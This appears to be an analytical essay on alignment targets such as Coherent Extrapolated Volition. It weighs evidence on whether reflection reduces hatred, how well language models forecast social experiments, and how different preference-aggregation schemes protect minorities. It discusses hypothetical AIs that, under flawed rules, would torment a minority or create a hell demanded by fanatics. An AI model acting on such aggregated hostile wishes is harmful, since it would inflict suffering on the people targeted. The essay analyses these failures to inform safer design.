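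That supposition could easily be wrong. The long experiments involved different people and different groups from the short ones, and nobody randomly assigned similar people to either one hour or a thousand hours. Effects can also change direction as the dose rises. Lowe describes a study by Anderberg and colleagues in which native German students' bias in favour of their own group rose with the share of immigrants among their peers until that share reached about half, and then fell. Extrapolating from the classes with few immigrants would have given the wrong prediction for the classes with many.

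More contact also differs from more thought, and the little evidence on amounts of thinking is mixed. Listeners who processed a canvasser's conversation more deeply were no more persuaded by it. The weekend of deliberation did far more than most ten-minute exercises, but it also involved a lot of contact with opponents.

Anyone who argues that a larger, untested dose of reflection would work also needs evidence. Centuries of thought might lead Dale to give up his hatred or to find better arguments for it. The small effects are a reason to doubt that hatred goes away easily, but only a weak reason to doubt that it ever would. How much evidence we should demand depends on the decision. Philosophers can leave the question open, but a developer about to let an AI act on everyone's extrapolated wishes, including Dale's, would need positive evidence that long reflection reduces hatred like his.

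### From average warmth to strong hostility

Most of the experiments report the average change among participants, usually on a measure of warmth or general prejudice. For alignment, the change among the most hostile people matters more. A small average change could leave far fewer extremely hostile people, or almost as many as before.

Suppose that hostility to refugees follows a normal curve, and that the most hostile 10% of people want refugees to suffer. Those people are at least 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Now suppose that reflection makes everybody less hostile by the same amount, and that people stop wanting refugees to suffer once they drop below that threshold. After a shift of one standard deviation, only those who started more than 2.28 standard deviations above the average would still want refugees to suffer.

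| Uniform shift | Thermometer points | Share still beyond the threshold | People, out of eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 800 million |
| 0.08σ, Lowe's average for contact alone | 2 | 8.7% | 690 million |
| 0.4σ, close to the older estimates for contact | 8 | 4.6% | 370 million |
| 1σ | 21 | 1.1% | 90 million |
| 2σ | 42 | 0.05% | 4 million |

A shift of 0.4σ would more than halve the number of people with the hostile preference, although it would move the average person by only 8 points. A shift of 2σ, 25 times Lowe's average, would still leave about four million people with it. These figures depend on the shape of the curve, and extreme hostility may be more common than a normal curve predicts.

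The estimates also depend on everyone moving equally. If most people moved by 1σ but the most hostile 10% moved only half as far, 3.7% would remain beyond the threshold instead of 1.1%. If the most hostile 10% moved twice as far, only 0.05% would remain. A few people who never change would have an even larger effect. If one in ten of the most hostile did not move at all while everyone else moved by 2σ, about 84 million people would remain instead of four million, and nearly all of them would be people who had not moved.

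The experiments had conflicting results on whether hostile people change their views more or less than others. Debating an antisemitic conspiracy theory with a chatbot had the largest effect on people who had rated Jews unfavourably. But conversations about immigrants seem to have strengthened the support of mild supporters more than they won over opponents. Neither experiment focused on people who wanted others to suffer.

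In three large deliberative polls, *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together. If their opinions stay as spread out as before, the figures in the table still hold, but different people end up in the tail. If opinions become more spread out, the tail can grow even when the average person becomes less hostile. Suppose hostility falls by 0.08σ on average, but individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.5σ, regardless of where people start. The share of people beyond the threshold, who want refugees to suffer, would rise from 10% to about 11%.

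Researchers could check for this by reporting how many people remain above a high threshold, but they would need about three times as many participants. An experiment needs about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.08 standard deviations. It would need about 7,500 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the corresponding fall in the share of people above the threshold, from 10% to 8.7%.

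### Can AI forecast social experiments?

CEV requires an AI to predict what people would want after reflection, without anyone having to reflect. Language models can already predict the results of many ordinary experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 preregistered survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

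Language models get better at predicting people's responses when they are trained on past experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than it had before training, in studies left out of the training data.

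The most impressive forecasts are in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the registration documents of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, and half the forecasts were within 0.053σ of the result. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a typical error of 0.082σ. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly good, with wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict.

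An error of 0.053σ is still two-thirds of the average effect of contact alone, so forecasts this accurate might not distinguish a useful programme from a useless one. Effects on prejudice may also be unusually hard to forecast. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites research in which models predicted the results of economic field experiments well overall but did worse on those involving gender, ethnicity and social norms.

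### Simulating how people change their minds

Simulating a discussion is closer to what CEV would need, but the results are worse. The best results come from *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which repeated three foreign-policy experiments with simulated groups. Some groups discussed a decision as equals, and others advised a leader. The treatments affected simulated and human groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons.

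To predict how much hostility would remain after reflection, we need to know the size of the change as well as its direction. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, had five models play participants in America in One Room, the deliberative poll from 2019. The models answered questions about the opposing party before and after reading balanced briefings. Real participants' hostility had fallen by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the hostility of the participants GPT-5.1 simulated rose by 0.50 points. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta exaggerated the real fall by five to seven times, and one from DeepSeek showed almost no change.

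Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on nonpolitical subjects such as gardening, chess and the history of pasta. The people simulated by GPT-5.1 and Google's model still became less hostile by 0.75 points. So an argument may not be the reason a simulated person becomes more tolerant after reading it. The comparison with real participants is a little unfair, because the real participants also spent a long weekend talking to one another. Newer models might do better.

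*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including two from the GPT-6 family, on a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 simulated citizens from the records of real respondents. During the real three-day session, the share who wanted to resume construction barely changed, from 59.3% to 59.2%. In all six models, the simulated citizens ended with a majority for halting it. Every model could state the real panel's decision when asked directly, but its simulation still didn't reproduce that decision.

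The simulated citizens also ended up with similar opinions when they couldn't see what anyone else had said. When Jang and colleagues showed them an argument against their position, they were less likely to switch sides if it was attributed to another participant than if it had no source. When the same argument was presented as their own earlier statement, 81% to 93% switched. Such models can't show what people would want if they had grown up farther together, because other participants hardly influence them.

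Predicting one particular person is harder still. 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a test in which models read interviews with 54 people and predicted their answers. The best model predicted people's current beliefs correctly about 78% of the time, but their responses to a new situation only 69% of the time. When participants were asked again two weeks later, their answers were consistent 86% of the time. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly judged whether someone would change at all only 49% of the time, though when it correctly expected a change, it was usually right about the direction. An AI extrapolating Dale's values would need to know above all whether he would change.

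*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins, which are simulated copies of real people. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) reports that researchers gave GPT-4.1 detailed information on 1,784 people, but its copies were hardly more accurate than copies based on 14 demographic facts. The copies represented people with moderate political and religious views more accurately than others. They were also more likely than the real people to say that others can be trusted. An AI with these faults would be least reliable about people with extreme views, and might make them seem nicer than they are.

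### When training favours the answer

Developers train models to be fair and to avoid expressing hatred, which is sensible for an assistant but can make hateful people harder to simulate. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) notes that models tend to give socially approved answers, and that alignment training may suppress biases that real people have. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that refusals of apparently harmful tasks usually make simulations worse. If a model predicted that Dale would stop hating refugees after five centuries of thought, the prediction might reflect something about Dale, or just the kind of answer the model's developers had rewarded.

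The bias doesn't always favour tolerance, since GPT-5.1's partisans became increasingly hostile. Wali and Tayyab think the models relied on stereotypes of how partisans behave. A model with a strong enough stereotype of a bigot might predict that Dale would never change, whatever he learned.

Checking that the simulated Dale talks like the real one would not solve this. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three fairly old and small models to simulate 59,508 participants in climate experiments across 62 countries. The simulated answers were about as realistic as those from simple statistical methods, but the models' errors in estimating the treatment effects were twice as large. Giving the models examples from similar people made their answers more realistic but their estimates of the effects mostly worse.

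Li and Ji also found that the models linked attitudes to behaviour too closely. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 among the people GPT-4o-mini simulated. A model with the same fault might predict that Dale would stop harming refugees as soon as he spoke more kindly of them.

It would be useful to test models on cases in which hostility rose, as it did after refugees arrived on the Greek islands and in discussions among prejudiced students. The cases should be new ones that were not in the models' training data. If a model predicted that tolerance would increase there too, we should discount its optimistic forecast about Dale. Forecasts will probably get better. On the same set of papers, Vivalt found that the average squared error fell from 0.030 for GPT-5.1 to 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. But Vivalt could measure those errors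 because the trials had ended and the results were public, whereas nobody will have a result to compare with a forecast of what Dale would want after five centuries of reflection.

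## What remaining hostility would do under different alignment targets

If Dale still wanted refugees to suffer after five centuries of simulated reflection, whether any refugee came to harm would depend on how the AI combined his wish with everyone else's. In a town of 1,000 people, ten residents like Dale would lose any ordinary vote, but under one bargaining scheme proposed for CEV they could get almost anything they asked for.

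### The coherence rule

CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. In Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, a wish becomes more coherent as more people share it and as they hold it more strongly or on more settled grounds. It becomes less coherent as people oppose it, though muddled opposition counts for less. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore block a mild, muddled preference held by 60%.

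This rule stops scattered hatreds, and it can also stop a hatred shared by a small group. For example, if all ten residents hate the refugees, the refugees object at least as strongly, and some of their neighbours object too.

Objections also count for more than proposals, especially when the prediction is uncertain or hard to understand. Yudkowsky imagines a prediction that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. Similarly, a prediction that a wiser humanity would want refugees punished, for reasons nobody today could follow, would not be enough to justify punishing them.

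The protection fails when most people hate the same minority. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 residents firmly want the town's 50 refugees to suffer, the refugees object just as firmly, and nobody else cares. To block the persecution, each objection would have to count at least 12 times as much as each wish in favour (600 ÷ 50). But that weighting would also give people like Dale more power, because any 50 determined residents could block something that 600 others wanted, such as letting refugees' children into the school.

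Under some rules, a majority wouldn't need to feel strongly about hurting a minority for an AI to do it. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers an AI that follows the Condorcet criterion, under which an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote must win. If 51% of people agreed with one another about everything and thought it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49%, this AI would hurt them as much as possible. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would drop the idea to avoid a civil war, but a powerful enough AI would remove that risk.

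### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky suggests that a Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded, who could answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests putting the Judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else. This secrecy is meant to keep them from adjusting the process until they like the result.

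The Judge can't reject every future that contains something horrifying. Yudkowsky is certain that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies people today. An example on Arbital is ancient Greeks appalled by a future in which nobody dies gloriously in battle. The Judge has to distinguish that kind of shock from justified horror, and a Judge who shared the majority's hatred might see nothing wrong with a persecution.

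Appointing more Judges would make them less likely to approve persecution but more likely to reject good futures. If 60% of people share the hatred, a Judge picked at random has a 60% chance of approving the persecution. If ten Judges picked at random all had to approve, the chance would fall to 0.6%. But if each had a 20% chance of rejecting a good future because it looked strange, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of the ten would reject it. Judges also can't amend a future, so if it is wonderful for everyone except one persecuted group, they must accept the persecution or give up the rest.

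### Bargaining with people who want a hell

Another way to protect minorities is to make majorities bargain with them. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. A proposal on Arbital applies this idea to CEV, with delegates who represent people instead of theories. They negotiate and then vote. The AI counts the votes normally, but while negotiating, the delegates must act as if it will pick one vote at random and obey it. A majority of 51% would then have to make concessions, since it would be bargaining as if it had a 49% chance of losing everything.

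Cederborg (2023) objects in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this rewards people for wanting to harm others. If a few fanatics believe that all heretics deserve the worst punishment possible, their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the heretics' delegates offer them something they prefer to a small chance of it happening. The heretics' delegates have to treat that chance as real, so they will concede a great deal to remove it.

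In his note accepting this objection, Yudkowsky supposes that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future is worth 0, hell is worth −100. To the other 99%, a randomly chosen dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. This is slightly worse than an empty future, so they would rather give the fanatics the entire future than choose a dictator at random, as long as the fanatics didn't use it to hurt them.

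The result depends on how many people want a hell and how bad it would be.

| Share who want a hell | Badness of hell, relative to the goodness of heaven | Value of a random dictator to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100 times | 0.95 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 times | about 0 |
| 1% | 100 times | −0.01 |
| 7% | 100 times | −6.07 |

The 0.05% is the share that remained in the earlier calculation about the most hostile people, even after a very large drop in everyone's hostility. The 7% is roughly the lowest share of respondents in any country in the six-country survey who said they would create a system of eternal punishment. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because those respondents wanted to punish only people who deserved it, and some may have answered carelessly.

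When the value is well below zero, the concession can itself be terrible, because almost any cruelty could count as a compromise if the AI could think of something far worse. In the last row, the other 93% would accept a future worth −6 to avoid a random dictator worth −6.07. In Cederborg's example, the fanatics settle for a lesser punishment in which the AI creates and torments vast numbers of minds that each heretic cares about.

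Someone who wants to torture everybody can therefore demand more than someone who wants to do a little harm. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot this flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV. The parliament looked safer in its original role, representing moral theories, because they seldom imply that other moral theories should suffer, whereas people sometimes want other people to suffer.

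Cederborg also examines some possible repairs. Delegates could be allowed to vote only for options that make nobody worse off, but with billions of people no such option exists, since even sparing the heretics makes things worse for the fanatics. Dropping the pretence of a random draw would remove the fanatics' advantage, but it would again let a 51% majority do what it liked.

A third approach is to give each person's preferences numerical scores, rescale them so that each person's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and add them up. This favours anyone who cares about only one outcome. Suppose there are *N* options, and Bob gives one of them a score of 1 and the rest 0. His scores have a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*, so rescaling puts his favourite about √*N* points ahead of everything else. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half equally, the gap between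 the two halves is only 2 points. With a million options, Bob therefore counts as much as 500 such people (√1,000,000 ÷ 2). With 10²² options, he counts as much as 50 billion, and an AI could probably consider far more futures than that. If the only future Bob accepted contained a hell, the AI would choose that future for everyone.

### Leaving hostile wishes out

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, when adding up what people want. He thought that people with such preferences still belong to the moral community and that their other preferences should count.

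Harsanyi also idealizes preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), where he defines informed preferences as those a person would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He disregards preferences that people have talked themselves into because they seem fashionable, which might cover someone who hates refugees only to fit in. His separate exclusion of malicious preferences suggests that he didn't expect information and sincerity to remove all malice.

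The exclusion would be hard to apply in some cases. Dale's wish is clearly antisocial, but a refugee might want the man who burned down her shop to suffer, and it is less obvious that an AI should ignore that wish. Martin is also a hard case, since he wants the refugees gone only because he thinks it would reduce burglary. The exclusion would also do nothing about Ruth's indifference.

Under Cederborg's proposal, an AI would count a preference about Steve only if the preference showed concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Dale's wish for a refugee to suffer would then not count, and the fanatics would lose their bargaining power. Cederborg thinks each person needs this kind of control over preferences about them because a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve could find a way around most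 other restrictions.

The rule depends on what counts as concern and what counts as a preference about someone. An inquisitor might sincerely want to torture Steve to save his soul. Dale might stop asking for refugees to suffer and instead ask for the town's only mosque to become a car park. The rule also protects only people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, so it might not cover minds that somebody creates later in order to hurt them. Cederborg thinks some control of this kind is necessary but not sufficient, and accepts that an AI with this rule would no longer simply do what a group wants.

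### Fixed limits and the case against them

A third option is to give people rights that no extrapolated wish can override. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) describes a man who doesn't want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly for a particular woman not to read it. If she has a right to decide what she reads, the strength of his wish doesn't matter. Similarly, a right against torture would protect the refugees no matter how many people wanted them tortured.

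Rights can also prevent an outcome that everyone prefers. Suppose that if one of them must read the book, the man would rather it be him, while the woman would most enjoy making him read it. If each decides only about their own reading, she reads it and he doesn't, although both would prefer that he read it and she didn't.

Yudkowsky opposes writing a bill of rights into CEV's starting rules. He argues that an AI can learn what counts as a right only from people who believe in it, so enforcing a right that most of humanity rejects on reflection would impose a minority's morality on everyone. He also argues that adding his own list would invite al-Qaeda's programmers to add theirs, and says that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. But he expects humanity to choose a bill of rights for the system that replaces CEV.

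But programmers influence the outcome even without a filter. Yudkowsky says that handing the decision to humanity is still a decision. The parliamentary scheme could have given the future to the most hateful people alive, even though its rules never mention hatred. Arbital's later procedure does filter out unconcern for others. The page defends this as poetic justice, since anyone who thinks it acceptable to act unilaterally can hardly complain when others unilaterally exclude them.

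This answer is most convincing for a few narrow limits, such as a ban on torture. The ban would protect everyone, including al-Qaeda's programmers, and wrongly forbidding some torture would do much less harm than wrongly allowing a permanent hell. The answer is less convincing for a long list of limits, because abolitionists writing one in 1800 might have included a permanent ban on interracial marriage.

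Another structural limit would give each person control over their own share of the future. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because the division could never be undone to correct its founders' mistakes, whereas a shared system could still divide itself later. He also worries about babies, whose present wishes may not include growing up into ordinary adults. Unless something else forbade it, Dale could use his share to create refugees and torture them.

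### Extrapolating fewer people

Extrapolating one person's wishes avoids combining those of many people, but removes the protection that other people's objections provide. If the AI's developers picked somebody at random, the parliamentary scheme's imaginary lottery would become real, with a 1% chance of hell in Yudkowsky's example. The developers could pick someone kind instead, but they would have to judge how that person would turn out after centuries of reflection.

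Yudkowsky's fallbacks include an imaginary civilization modelled on the nicest 1% of people. This would probably exclude Dale, but a town that hates refugees may consider someone nice for protecting it from them. Arbital also discusses extrapolating only the project's contributors, but argues that this would be unfair and give everyone else a reason to fight over the project. It argues instead for giving everyone alive an equal say, including people who have never heard of AI.

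A commenter on the page replies that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of most researchers, investors and regulators, who might then refuse to cooperate. Weighting people by their current power would solve that problem, but it would usually leave a persecuted minority with even less influence than it would have under equal weights.

### Doing without a single consensus

*Position*, the 2026 paper on following people's aspirations and not their flaws, proposes certain standards that even extrapolated wishes could not override. An AI would try to solve the user's problem competently, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Within those limits, it could adapt to different cultures. The paper argues that hostile majorities are too common for an AI simply to copy local values. For example, surveys find majorities against accepting homosexuality in countries with well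 over two billion adults in total, though that figure includes those who disagree with the majority.

An AI with these standards would refuse to invent crime figures about refugees. But Dale could honestly say that he wants refugees to suffer and ask for help drafting a law that would make them suffer. The paper uses "lawfulness" mainly to mean that rules should be predictable and apply to everyone impartially, but officials can enforce a cruel law predictably. Its proposal doesn't require an AI to grant every lawful request, and it assumes that developers will keep separate safeguards against harmful ones. Much of the protection for outgroups would have to come from those safeguards.

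Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, go further and argue that some disagreements would never be resolved, even with more education, information and time to think. They reject the assumption, which they find in CEV, that rational people would eventually agree under ideal conditions. They therefore think an AI should help people live together, as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise do. Under their proposal, communities would shape the systems they use, and authority would be spread across many institutions so that no group could dominate.

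This approach depends much less on reflection, because people can obey a rule they hate. Leibo and colleagues give the example of the US government enforcing school desegregation on people who disliked it. But the AI systems they describe would learn what is appropriate from approval and disapproval, and a hostile town would approve of an AI that shunned refugees. To prevent this, they rely on wider social constraints, developers' safeguards and the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. Desegregation likewise needed a national government willing to overrule local majorities.

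None of these targets can do without some goodwill towards outgroups, but they need it from different people.

| Target | What it needs from people's attitudes |
|---|---|
| CEV with the coherence rule | No large majority that hates the same minority, and enough people who object to persecution |
| CEV with a Last Judge | A Judge who recognizes persecution even when most people approve of it |
| Parliamentary CEV | Almost nobody who sincerely wants extreme harm |
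| Harsanyi's exclusion | Developers who recognize hostility, and a public that isn't indifferent |
| Cederborg's rule | Concern for beings whose wishes the AI doesn't extrapolate |
| Fixed limits | Authors who extend the limits to groups they dislike |
| One person or a selected group | Very little hatred or indifference in those few people |
| A floor of honesty, competence and lawfulness | Lawmakers or developers who protect outgroups |
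| Permanent disagreement | Outsiders willing to restrain a hostile community |

A small drop in everyone's hostility would improve outcomes under some of these targets far more than under others. Suppose hostility is normally distributed and 52% of people would support a law against refugees. A fall of 0.08σ, Lowe's average for contact alone, would reduce support to about 49% and defeat the law. In Yudkowsky's example, the same fall would reduce the share who want a hell from 1% to about 0.8%. A random dictator would then be worth about 0.19 to everyone else, so they would still be willing to give up around four-fifths of the value of the future to avoid one.
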